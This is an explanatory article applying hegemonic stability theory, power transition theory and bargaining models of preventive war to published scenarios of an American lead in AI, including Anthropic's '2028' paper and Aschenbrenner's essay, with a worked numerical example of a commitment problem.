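# Hegemonic stability and power transition theory in scenarios of an American AI lead

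## Two theories of power and order, and what an AI lead is

Hegemonic stability theory and power transition theory are accounts from international relations of how the distribution of power among states affects order and war. Economists and political scientists developed the first in the 1970s to explain why the world economy held together in some periods and broke down in others. The second dates from a 1958 textbook and concerns the causes of the largest wars. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence because many published scenarios of advanced AI end well only if the United States and its allies stay far enough ahead to set safety rules for everyone. A writer who relies on that condition has to answer whether one country's lead in AI makes the world safer, a question both theories address.

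### Why a scenario needs a theory of states

A narrative scenario is a chronological story about a possible future, with governments and companies as its characters. Writers use it to work out how one development might lead to the next, usually without claiming that events will go exactly that way. A good ending is the outcome the scenario presents as acceptable or desirable.

Much of the detail in these scenarios is technical, such as how fast AI systems improve or how many chips each side owns, but it does not settle how they end. Suppose an American company builds systems a year ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the Chinese government concludes that it cannot catch up. It might accept American inspectors in return for a share of the benefits, or it might sabotage American data centres while it still can. The technology and the lead are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on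 how a state behaves when it falls behind.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman (2026) make a similar complaint that policy arguments over AI often rest on hidden assumptions, and they say governments should therefore plan for several futures. The article's opening, as reprinted by Kritik Bakis (2026), lists several disagreements, including whether superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) is coming, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really set on beating the United States to the frontier. A scenario writer has to take a position on all of these and then decide what the losing side does once it sees that it is losing.

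### Hegemonic stability theory

A hegemon is a state with enough power to make and enforce the main rules of the international system. According to hegemonic stability theory, international order and cooperation are most likely when one state is dominant and willing to take on the burden of upholding them.

The economist Charles Kindleberger first set out the reasoning in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the 1930s slump. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces the idea partly to Kindleberger's own life, since he had lived through the Depression and later helped draft the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. Kindleberger saw that the world economy had been fairly stable under British leadership in the late nineteenth century and under American leadership after 1945, and had collapsed in between. Between the wars, Britain was willing to support the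 system but no longer could, while the United States had the means but was not yet willing. Supporting it was expensive, and required a country to keep its market open to other countries' goods, lend abroad long-term when times were bad, and supply cash in a crisis. No country did this, and Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

That conclusion rests on the economics of public goods. A public good is a benefit, such as protection from a dangerous technology, that others enjoy whether or not they help provide it. Webb and Krasner (1989) set out the argument in *Hegemonic stability theory*. Every country gains from a stable world economy, including the countries that do nothing to maintain it. A small or medium-sized country knows that its own contribution would hardly change the outcome, so it free-rides, looking after its own interests and hoping that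 others will contribute. If there are only small and medium-sized countries, they all reason this way and the world ends up with too little stability. A very large country can make the difference by itself, and it gains enough from the result to contribute even if nobody else does.

Eichengreen (1987) put this kind of reasoning into a small model in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. Two countries keep their currencies at fixed values. Either can break the arrangement by devaluing, which gains it extra output *g* but does damage *c* to the world as a whole. Each country bears that damage in proportion to its size. If the other country does not retaliate, a country with a share *s* of the world economy therefore profits from devaluing whenever *g* is larger than *s* × *c*. If *g* is 3 and *c* is 10, a country with a tenth of the world economy gains 3 and loses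 1, so it devalues. A country with nine tenths would gain 3 and lose 9, so it keeps its currency fixed.

By the same arithmetic, being large makes a state reliable but not necessarily good at enforcing the rules. If the leader can punish a breach only by devaluing in turn, it would win back 3 but lose 9, so it lets the breach pass.

The currency example applies only loosely to AI. A small state that skips safety tests gets the whole benefit of the faster system and bears a small part of a worldwide risk. But it would also lose everything in a bad enough accident, so its temptation to cheat depends on how likely its rulers think such an accident is.

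Kindleberger's hegemon is benevolent, paying more than its share and leaving everyone better off. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner kept the link between dominance and order but gave the hegemon a different motive. Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) derives trade policy from four aims that states pursue: political power, national income, growth and social stability. A dominant state favours open trade because it raises the state's income and power at little risk to its security. It can also entice or force others to go along. In this coercive version, the leader may threaten to cut off trade and investment until other countries share the costs, and it may keep most of the benefit. Robert Keohane, another political scientist, named the theory in a 1980 paper that summarised it, though by Cohen's account he did not agree with it.

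Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argues that readers must keep the two strands separate because they rest on different ideas of what a leader does. In an AI scenario, a benevolent leader shares safety techniques and AI-designed medicines and asks for inspections in return, while a coercive one withholds compute (advanced chips and the processing they supply) from governments that refuse inspections.

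A minor state might put up with either treatment, but a major rival is a harder case. The coercive strand, unlike Kindleberger's, helps explain why. Webb and Krasner point out that a powerful state may turn down an arrangement that would make it richer if the arrangement strengthens others so much more that it threatens the state's security. Both strands also require the thing at stake to be a public good. Protection from a runaway AI system or an engineered plague fits reasonably well, but the lead itself does not, because one country can be ahead only if another is behind.

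All of these writers had American decline on their minds. The United States produced about a third of world output in 1950 and less than a quarter twenty-five years later, and they wanted to know what would follow. Gilpin made the most general theory out of the worry. A leading state builds an order that suits it; power then drifts towards other states, which press for new rules. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, defines an unstable system as one in which economic, technological and other changes are wearing away the hierarchy among states. In the summary by Joshua Goldstein that appears in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, Gilpin's system is stable only while no state thinks the benefits of changing it exceed the costs. This takes Gilpin some way from Kindleberger. Order now lasts because challenging it does not pay, which is close to the reasoning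 of the second theory. (The bold claim that a hegemon is both necessary and sufficient for order has fared badly against the historical record.)

### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski published power transition theory in 1958. It holds that rough equality among the great powers makes war more likely, that a large imbalance keeps the peace, and that the weaker side is the likely attacker. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981) restated the theory and contrasted it with older ones, above all balance of power theory, which holds the opposite on all three points.

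He pictured the world as a pyramid, with the most powerful nation at the top and the other great powers just below it. The dominant nation and its supporters set up the international order and divide its benefits among themselves. A state that becomes strong later had no part in that division, and the established powers are seldom willing to give it more than a small share. Such a state is often dissatisfied, meaning that it thinks the existing order serves it badly and wants to change that order.

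In power transition theory, states climb the pyramid mainly by growing. In balance-of-power theory, a state's own resources are more or less fixed, so it gains strength by adding allies or breaking up its enemies' alliances. Organski and Kugler instead trace power to population, economic productivity and the political system's efficiency in gathering resources for national purposes. Because countries develop at different times and differ enormously in size, a populous latecomer can catch up with the leader without conquest, and the leader can do little to prevent this by changing alliances.

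Power transition theorists expect major war to be most likely when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity with the dominant state, meaning rough equality of power, or overtakes it. Wars are also longest and largest under these conditions, according to a University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions* (2000), a later book in this tradition by Ronald Tammen and colleagues. Dissatisfaction matters as well as parity because a challenger content with the existing order has little reason to fight over it.

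Power transition theory predicts that the challenger will be the one to attack, although it is still the weaker of the two. It has grown quickly, expects to keep growing, and wants a position to match. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war from it.

Goldstein, quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, calls the approach conservative because it recommends protecting the status quo and resisting the erosion of American predominance. This is the usual policy advice, and it makes an American AI lead look attractive because the lead would delay parity. But the advice assumes that the leader is satisfied with the existing order. Rauch, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the dominant power's behaviour matters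 much more than the traditional theory allows, and that theorists should treat its satisfaction as a variable, as they do a challenger's. A government that used superior AI to rewrite the international order in its own favour would be a dominant but dissatisfied state.

### From months of lead to national power

An AI lead is how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, usually given in months. Both theories concern gaps in national power, which can differ from the gap in AI systems. A country may be ahead in models but behind in chips, or ahead in both but slow to use AI in its firms and public bodies. Chang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, finds that the existing discussion lacks both precise concepts and data. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, report that the United States and China together employ 70 percent of the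 top machine-learning researchers and command 90 percent of the world's computing power. Those combined totals show the two countries' lead over everyone else but not the gap between the two.

Judgments of American decline also depended on what was measured. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner put the end of American hegemony at various dates between 1960 and the mid-1970s. Webb and Krasner later reviewed the measures and found that American output fell from 58 percent of the total for the industrial countries of the OECD in 1953 to 39 percent in 1975, then stopped falling. The American share of world monetary reserves fell from 50 percent in 1950 to 14 percent in 1986. Someone looking only at reserves would have thought hegemony was over, even though the United States still had by far the largest economy in the world. Webb and Krasner gave more weight to the size of the economy and conceded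 that the early predictions, including Krasner's own, had stretched a trend too far. Claims that the AI gap is closing or widening need the same care over what is being compared.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted in August on the American Political Science Association's server, proposes how a lead in AI models could turn into power in Organski's sense. It argues that AI acts on the sources of power themselves, whereas scholars have tended to treat it as one capability among others or as the business of one sector. Power transition theorists already derive power from demographic, economic and political capacity, and a general-purpose technology can change all three. On this argument, AI belongs inside the theory, as something that changes the growth paths of the leader and the challenger.

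This is a conceptual proposal, with no estimate of how much any path would change. It does show why an AI lead measured in months cannot simply be treated as a gap in power. On this view, better models matter to the extent that they raise output or help a government mobilise its resources, and both depend on adoption.

The proposal also challenges the old assumption that power transitions are slow. In the University of Hawaii summary, population is the slowest of the three sources of power to change and political capacity the quickest. If AI systems can do the work of people, a country with enough compute could in effect add workers within months. China's potential to overtake the United States has always rested heavily on its large population, which would then matter less. A transition that Organski expected to take generations could speed up, stall or reverse within the few years that most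 AI scenarios cover.

### The gap that widens

A wide and stable power gap is peaceful under both theories, but for different reasons. In hegemonic stability theory, the leader must pay for order or enforce it, and a strong state that does neither (like the United States between the wars) leaves the world without order. In power transition theory, peace holds because the challenger would lose. A country that kept its AI advantage to itself and did nothing for anyone else's safety would not provide the leadership that Kindleberger thought order required, but it could still be far enough ahead to keep the peace under Organski's theory.

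The table extends the comparison to other gaps. Its entries are tendencies at best. Wohlforth observes that most scholars of international relations long ago gave up looking for a simple causal link between how power is distributed and whether states fight or cooperate.

| Gap between leader and challenger | Hegemonic stability theory | Power transition theory |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, stable | Order, if the leader will pay for it or enforce it | Peace, because the challenger would lose |
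| Wide, narrowing | Rules weaken as the leader loses the means to uphold them | Danger grows as a dissatisfied challenger nears parity |
| Wide, widening | The leader has more means to uphold order; no account of a rival's fear | Parity recedes, so war looks less likely; no account of a rival's fear |
| Narrow, stable | Weak order, since no state gains enough to pay alone | Lasting danger if the challenger is dissatisfied |
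| Narrow, challenger overtaking | Order decays until a new leader takes over | Greatest danger |
| Narrow, leader pulling away | Order may form once the leader is strong enough | Danger should ease with distance; no account of the time in between |

Scenarios with a good ending led by America mostly describe a widening gap, and the two theories are of little help there. Krasner comes closest, since he expected openness when a hegemonic state is in its ascendancy. But his subject was trade, and a country that loses ground in trade does not usually fear for its survival. Organski's challenger goes to war out of confidence, because it has grown and expects to keep growing. A state that falls further behind each month has no such prospects, but we can't infer from Organski's theory that it will remain peaceful, because the theory is about the ambitions of rising states and barely covers what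 a declining state might do out of fear.

Those fears belong to an older line of thought. Organski and Kugler themselves begin with the idea that when one nation gains greatly in power, others may become afraid and fight to undo the gain, or the gaining nation may attack to make its advantage permanent. A state that starts a preventive war fights now because it expects its position to be worse later. Levy, in *Preventive War*, connects this logic to the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit greater power once it has it. The problem would be acute if the lead seemed about to become a decisive strategic advantage, one that would let its holder impose its will on every rival.

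A Chinese government in that position would be both the weaker party, like Organski's attacker, and the declining one. Two bodies of theory would then predict that the same state is likely to attack, but for opposite reasons. The reason matters in practice because a wider lead discourages an ambitious challenger but may provoke a frightened one.

### Five questions for any scenario

Neither theory covers the whole of a typical AI scenario, so it helps to identify the assumptions its ending depends on. Asking five questions will identify most of them.

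1. Which way does the gap move? The answer should name the measure (models, chips or adoption) and the speed. A lead of a year that holds steady and a lead of three months that doubles every quarter are different situations, even if they end at the same distance.

2. What does the trailing state do? It can race, steal, bargain, sabotage, fight or give in. A scenario in which it does nothing in particular has made the strongest assumption of all.

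3. Who pays for safety? If the leader pays, it may do so in money or in time, by slowing its own work and letting rivals close in. Eichengreen concluded from monetary history that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system tends to wear down its capacity to go on doing so. A small group of states could also share the bill, a possibility that Keohane held against the theory he had named.

4. Why do others comply? They may profit from the rules, or they may fear punishment, in which case the leader needs a punishment that does not hurt it more than its target. Allies and rivals will often need separate answers.

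5. What keeps the ending in place? A lead is a fact about one moment, and most good endings have to last for decades. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades and returned to where they would have been without the war. If a rival keeps its people, its industry and its grievances, a scenario has to explain why the same recovery would not happen after a defeat in AI.

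## The case that a commanding democratic lead lets democracies set the rules

The most detailed case for an American lead is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is itself competing for that lead. The paper describes two versions of the year 2028 to show what Anthropic thinks will happen with and without tighter controls. In the first, the United States and its allies are far ahead and write the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese developers are a few months behind and authoritarian governments have a large say in those rules. Anthropic published the paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China and a debate in Congress over chip exports. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* treats the timing as deliberate. The ideas behind the two scenarios go back to two essays from 2024.

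### A coalition and a margin for safety

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", because otherwise authoritarian states might overpower them and would be free to abuse their own people. North (2025) reprints the essay's passages on world politics with sceptical comments.

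Amodei called his plan an entente, a term he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), a hostile reply, quotes the central passage. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and take the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the prospect as the "long-term hegemony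 of Western democracies".

The plan combines the benevolent strand of hegemonic stability theory, through sharing the benefits, with the coercive strand, through military superiority and the denial of chips. Unlike Kindleberger's public goods, these benefits are what economists call a club good, because the coalition can withhold them from anyone who stays out. This gives governments a reason to join, but only as long as outsiders cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere.

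Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had based his case on military power a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to produce a century of progress in weapons in less than a decade. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers but was twenty or thirty years ahead in technology. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as lopsided, and could even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, which would be a decisive strategic advantage.

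Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for safety. At some critical moment, developers may need to slow down, perhaps by six months, or move much of their compute from making systems more capable to making them trustworthy. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not.

He has little faith in a treaty between equals, because if a few months decide everything, each side has too much to gain from cheating first. He therefore argues that the United States should get ahead and "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once it is clear that America will win, it would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

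Amodei made the case again in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the markets with a new model. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, he argued that export controls were needed to stop China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he also describes a margin, or "buffer", that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully while still comfortably beating the autocracies.

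### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for developing and using it. It particularly fears a Chinese lead in AI because authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. The company expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, in the form of what it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

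The paper distinguishes four fronts: the quality of each country's models, how well its firms and public bodies use them, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks model quality first but concedes that a country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

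In the favourable scenario, American policymakers have closed the gaps in export controls. The best American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the lead is still growing. The world economy depends on American AI, and Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. Better defences make it harder for Chinese hackers to get into American networks and stay there, and the size of the American advantage deters aggression.

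In the bad version, Washington has left the gaps open and loosened some controls. Chinese developers have kept up by using American chips in foreign data centres, which American law did not restrict when Anthropic was writing, and by distillation. The distillation Anthropic complains of involves collecting an American model's answers through thousands of fake accounts and training a copycat model on them. Their models are a little worse than the American ones, but a national programme called AI+ has spread them through the economy and the armed forces, and the balance of power has moved towards China. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many poorer countries, where their cheap, second-tier models are good enough for most customers.

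Anthropic's introduction to the paper describes Chinese firms as "even overtaking America", but in the bad scenario American models are still a few months ahead. Anthropic put the actual gap at several months or more in May 2026, so on models alone the scenario looks much like the present. China gains ground in the scenario through adoption and exports.

### From chips to leverage

The good scenario depends first on a lead in chips. More compute directly improves models and allows more experiments, which turn up better algorithms. As AI systems take over more of the research, each generation also helps build the next, so a lead in chips can grow into a lead in methods. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have escaped the full effect of their chip disadvantage only through smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and that closing these routes could produce the lead of 12 to 24 months.

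Neither hegemonic stability theory nor power transition theory covers this step, which depends on engineering and enforcement. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had considered chips a much weaker barrier. He thought China might well make large numbers of adequate chips within a few years, build power stations faster than America could, and steal the key algorithms. In his view, the lead depended above all on tight security at American laboratories.

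People also disagree about whether the controls are self-defeating. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that they pushed Chinese firms to build their own supply chain and made America lose its hold on foreign markets. Anthropic replies that Beijing's large chip programmes began years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. But in a note to his January essay, Amodei doubts that a delay of more than a few years is possible, because China will eventually make its own chips. An issue brief from ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, points out that the case for controls therefore depends on a forecast that transformative AI will arrive within two or three years. Amodei says he would refuse to sell the chips even if it took much longer, but the controls might then stop working before the lead had brought any benefit.

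Next, the lead has to give democracies time to set norms. Anthropic calls this time "critical breathing room". The idea that the strongest state writes the rules is a hegemonic stability claim, closer to Gilpin and Krasner than to Kindleberger. The paper does not explain how democracies would use this time to make rules, and nobody in its scenario drafts a standard, signs an agreement or inspects a data centre.

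A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) supplied some of the missing content. It proposed that qualified outsiders be required to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed, and the democracies would coordinate these rules.

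Such rules need a leader willing to adopt them at home first. In January Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. Kindleberger made much the same complaint about the United States between the wars, arguing that it was unwilling to lead.

A commanding lead also makes America a more attractive ally, and each new ally enlarges both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the norms. In the June essay, members share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out to be clear. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This combination of incentives and pressure again matches both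 versions of hegemonic stability theory. The terms are slightly softer than in 2024, because the coalition now also welcomes countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they meet its standards.

Anthropic expects a cycle in which "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead". Gilpin and Eichengreen expected the opposite, that a leader's advantage would shrink over time. The difference is that America earns money from leading in Anthropic's scenario. Kindleberger's leader kept its market open and lent money in bad times, while America sells its allies a product they want and puts the revenue into better models. These sales make the cycle more believable than most stories of benevolent leadership, but they also make it vulnerable to a cheaper seller, which China becomes in the second scenario.

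The last step in the argument is that the lead would give America leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic also says that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead. This extends hegemonic stability theory from minor states to a major rival, the case where the theory is weakest. The paper does not address what America would offer in return. China's labs most want chips, but the lead depends on withholding them. Offering access to the best models is hardly safer if Chinese developers can copy them by distillation. That leaves the products of AI, such as medicines, and concessions on trade and other matters unrelated to AI.

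The leverage also depends on how much Beijing cares about being behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ plan never mentions superintelligence or human-level general AI, and that Chinese officials tend to compare AI to electricity or the steam engine. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories may not give up much for access to a slightly better model, and it would have less reason to panic about the gap. If AI becomes the main source of military power, as Anthropic expects, Beijing's priorities could change quickly.

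### The fear of a close race

Anthropic hopes to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". This reasoning is closer to power transition theory, which treats parity between rivals as dangerous. China, as the paper describes it, fits the theory's role of dissatisfied challenger. Anthropic cites Chinese military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them.

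In Anthropic's account, however, the damage from a close race happens inside companies and ministries, as firms release models with fewer checks and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Power transition theory is about war, so it doesn't support that claim. The second scenario involves more hacking and a gradual loss of influence but no war, so it is unclear what the close race would destabilise. Aschenbrenner's version of a tight race is closer to Organski's concern, because both sides keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence and even the winner comes close to destruction.

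Anthropic thus draws its hope from hegemonic stability theory and its fear from power transition theory. But the American lead has to grow from several months to a year or two, and both theories are least useful when the gap is widening.

### What Beijing does while it falls behind

The table puts the five questions about scenarios to the good version of 2028 and, for comparison, to Aschenbrenner's essay.

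| Question | Anthropic's first scenario | Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the gap move? | It widens in both chips and models, where it reaches 12 to 24 months | America keeps about two years in models, if it can prevent theft |
| What does the trailing state do? | Subsidises its chipmakers, smuggles and hacks, with less and less success | Mobilises, steals, may try sabotage, then bargains |
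| Who pays for safety? | Nobody gives up any of the lead | America does, by slowing down or diverting compute |
| Why do others comply? | Allies want the best AI; Beijing responds to leverage | Rivals know that they cannot win, and get a share of the benefits |
| What keeps the ending in place? | The lead and the coalition reinforce each other | A nonproliferation regime under American leadership |

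The least developed answer in Anthropic's column concerns the trailing state. Beijing continues what it was already doing, with less success, and tries nothing new. It does not put pressure on Taiwan or on the foreign companies that the chip supply depends on, and it does not attack a data centre. Anthropic says that the American advantage deters aggression, and a weak state would expect to lose a war. But the Chinese government in this scenario also expects to be weaker next year than it is now, which is the usual motive for preventive war. Aschenbrenner at least acknowledges the danger. He wants to offer the deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, and he expects strong incentives for a first strike early on.

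Beijing could also race harder. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks an entente virtually guarantees this and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race because he expects somebody to build human-level AI before anybody knows how to control it. If he is right about control, being first offers no protection unless the leader uses its extra time to stop development.

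*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that Amodei never mentions the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. The criticism also applies to the 2028 paper. Amodei does see part of the danger, warning in a note to his January essay that governments might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works against powerful AI, which could make conflict more likely. Yet he also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Communist Party leadership that took him at his word would see the American lead as a threat to its survival.

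Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would be easier for Beijing to accept. Its weakness is the commitment problem, because America would be making the promise when it least needed to keep it.

Another difficulty is that a lead protects people only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. In Anthropic's scenario, the lead grows and no American company delays a model to make it safer. Amodei admits to a "genuine tension" between taking care and staying ahead, but neither his January essay nor the paper specifies how long a lead America would need before it should begin to slow down. If companies always want a few more months' lead, they will never slow down.

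Anthropic describes a continuing contest with no finish line. If Amodei is right that chip controls can gain only a few years, something else has to keep the order in place by the early 2030s. One candidate is AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can catch the leader, a "runaway advantage" that Amodei fears in authoritarian hands. It would bring America close to a decisive strategic advantage and give Beijing even more to fear. The other is a coalition so large that its members follow the rules for their own reasons. That would be more durable and depend less on America staying a year or two ahead.

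### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic would benefit from much of what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a clear legal ban on distillation would protect its models, and government promotion of American AI abroad would bring it customers. It also has a grievance of its own. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, it accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. RealClearPolicy takes the bluntest view, that selling chips to China hurts Anthropic but not the United States. An earlier article in The Decoder reports that other critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, or point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

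Transformer makes the broader charge that technology companies have used the story of a race with China, which it traces from 2017 onwards, to win defence contracts, resist regulation and attract investment. It accepts that some advocates of the story sincerely believe it. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic.

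Commercial interest leads companies to different policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also talks about America winning, but argues that America wins by selling to the world. Each company has concluded that the national interest requires more or less what suits its own business. Separately, Jeffrey Ding calls the 2028 paper dogma in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter.

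Amodei has answered the charge of self-interest only indirectly. He lists AI companies among the dangers, after autocracies and democratic governments, and wants the public to watch them closely, though he admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. He maintains that export controls are in the public interest, and he says that many people urged Anthropic to stop opposing government policy because doing so might hurt the company. By his own account, however, Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold over the same year, so speaking out can't have done it much financial harm.

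His support for binding rules is better evidence of sincerity, because the tests he proposed in June would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the government could keep a new one off the market. It is not conclusive, since large companies can usually bear such rules more easily than small ones. Knowing Anthropic's motives would not settle whether controls lengthen the lead or whether the lead lets anyone set rules, but those motives are a good reason to look for evidence on both points from people who do not sell AI.

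## The case that an approaching decisive advantage invites attack

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead in models grows to a year or two and Beijing tries nothing new. Several scholars and policy analysts doubt that a trailing state would be so passive. They argue that a government which sees its rival approaching a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack first, whatever the rival intends, which would make the risk of attack highest shortly before the American plan succeeds.

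### Why governments that prefer peace may still fight

The reasoning comes from bargaining theory. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments fight when war is destructive and two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by settling on terms that reflect the likely outcome. Fearon identifies two problems that can prevent a settlement. Governments may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. Even if they understand each other perfectly, one may be unable to trust the other to keep the deal.

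That kind of distrust is called the commitment problem, and its best-known form arises when power is about to shift. A state that expects to weaken might be content with today's terms if they would last. But its rival will be able to demand more later, and no court or world government can hold the rival to the old terms. The declining state therefore compares war now with the worse bargains to come. If the expected decline is large relative to the losses from fighting, it attacks, even though a lasting deal would have left both sides better off.

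Fearon's declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. An American president's sincere promise never to attack China could therefore leave that fear in place. The argument also does not require either government to be greedy or mistaken about the other, so diplomacy that clears up misunderstandings would not remove the problem.

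Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides have to divide minus the total they could secure by fighting. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over, and one side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks when Δ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*.

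Powell's condition also covers disputes over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Giving up the pass weakens a state's position in later bargaining. Advanced chips have the same property, which helps explain why Washington finds it hard to offer them to Beijing in return for anything else. Concessions like these need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a large shift can.

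### A worked example

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over international rules. If they fight, the winner takes all of it permanently. The trailing state would win a war now with probability 0.4, but its rival is about to make a breakthrough that will permanently lower that probability to 0.05. The trailing state values each period at 0.9 times the one before, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. War reduces its payoff by 0.5.

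War now is worth 0.4/0.1 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the trailing state. If it stays at peace, its share after the breakthrough equals its chance of winning, 0.05. Receiving that share forever, starting next period, is worth 0.5 at the start of that period, or 0.45 today. Even if the leader hands over everything in the current period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so the trailing state attacks.

A deal that permanently gave the trailing state a share of 0.38 would be worth 3.8 to it and 6.2 to the leader, and both would prefer that to war. But the leader can't credibly offer this deal, because after the breakthrough it could take 0.95 and the trailing state couldn't stop it.

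The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | War now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.45 | Attack |
| Chance of winning falls only to 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Peace is possible |
| Chance falls to 0.05 in five equal steps | 3.5 | 3.52 | Peace is just possible |
| War costs 3 | 1 | 1.45 | Peace |
| Chance of winning is already down to 0.15 | 1 | 1.45 | Peace |

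The third row shows the effect of speed. The total decline is the same but happens in steps. After the first step, the trailing state could still threaten a war worth 0.33/0.1 − 0.5 = 2.8 to it, so the leader would have to concede at least that much to prevent one. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 to the trailing state.

The fourth row represents the nuclear objection. Fearon's own model is a little harsher, because the leading state demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which here would leave the trailing state with nothing after the breakthrough. Peace is then worth only 1, and at a war cost of 3, war and peace are worth the same. Powell's formula gives a similar result for very patient states. Facing a drop of 0.35, they fight unless war would destroy more than about a quarter of what is at stake. A nuclear exchange between the United States and China would surely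 destroy that much, but a cyberattack on some data centres would not, provided the fighting ended there. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether the fighting would end there.

### How a breakaway makes China the declining side

China could be in relative decline even as its economy, armed forces and AI systems improved, if its prospects in a conflict with the United States got worse. Power transition theory doesn't cover this situation because it is about challengers catching up. In the bargaining model, the danger depends on how far and how fast power is about to shift, in either direction, and the declining side has the motive for preventive war. That side is China when the United States pulls away and the United States when China closes the gap. Some proposals for slowing China by force follow from the second case.

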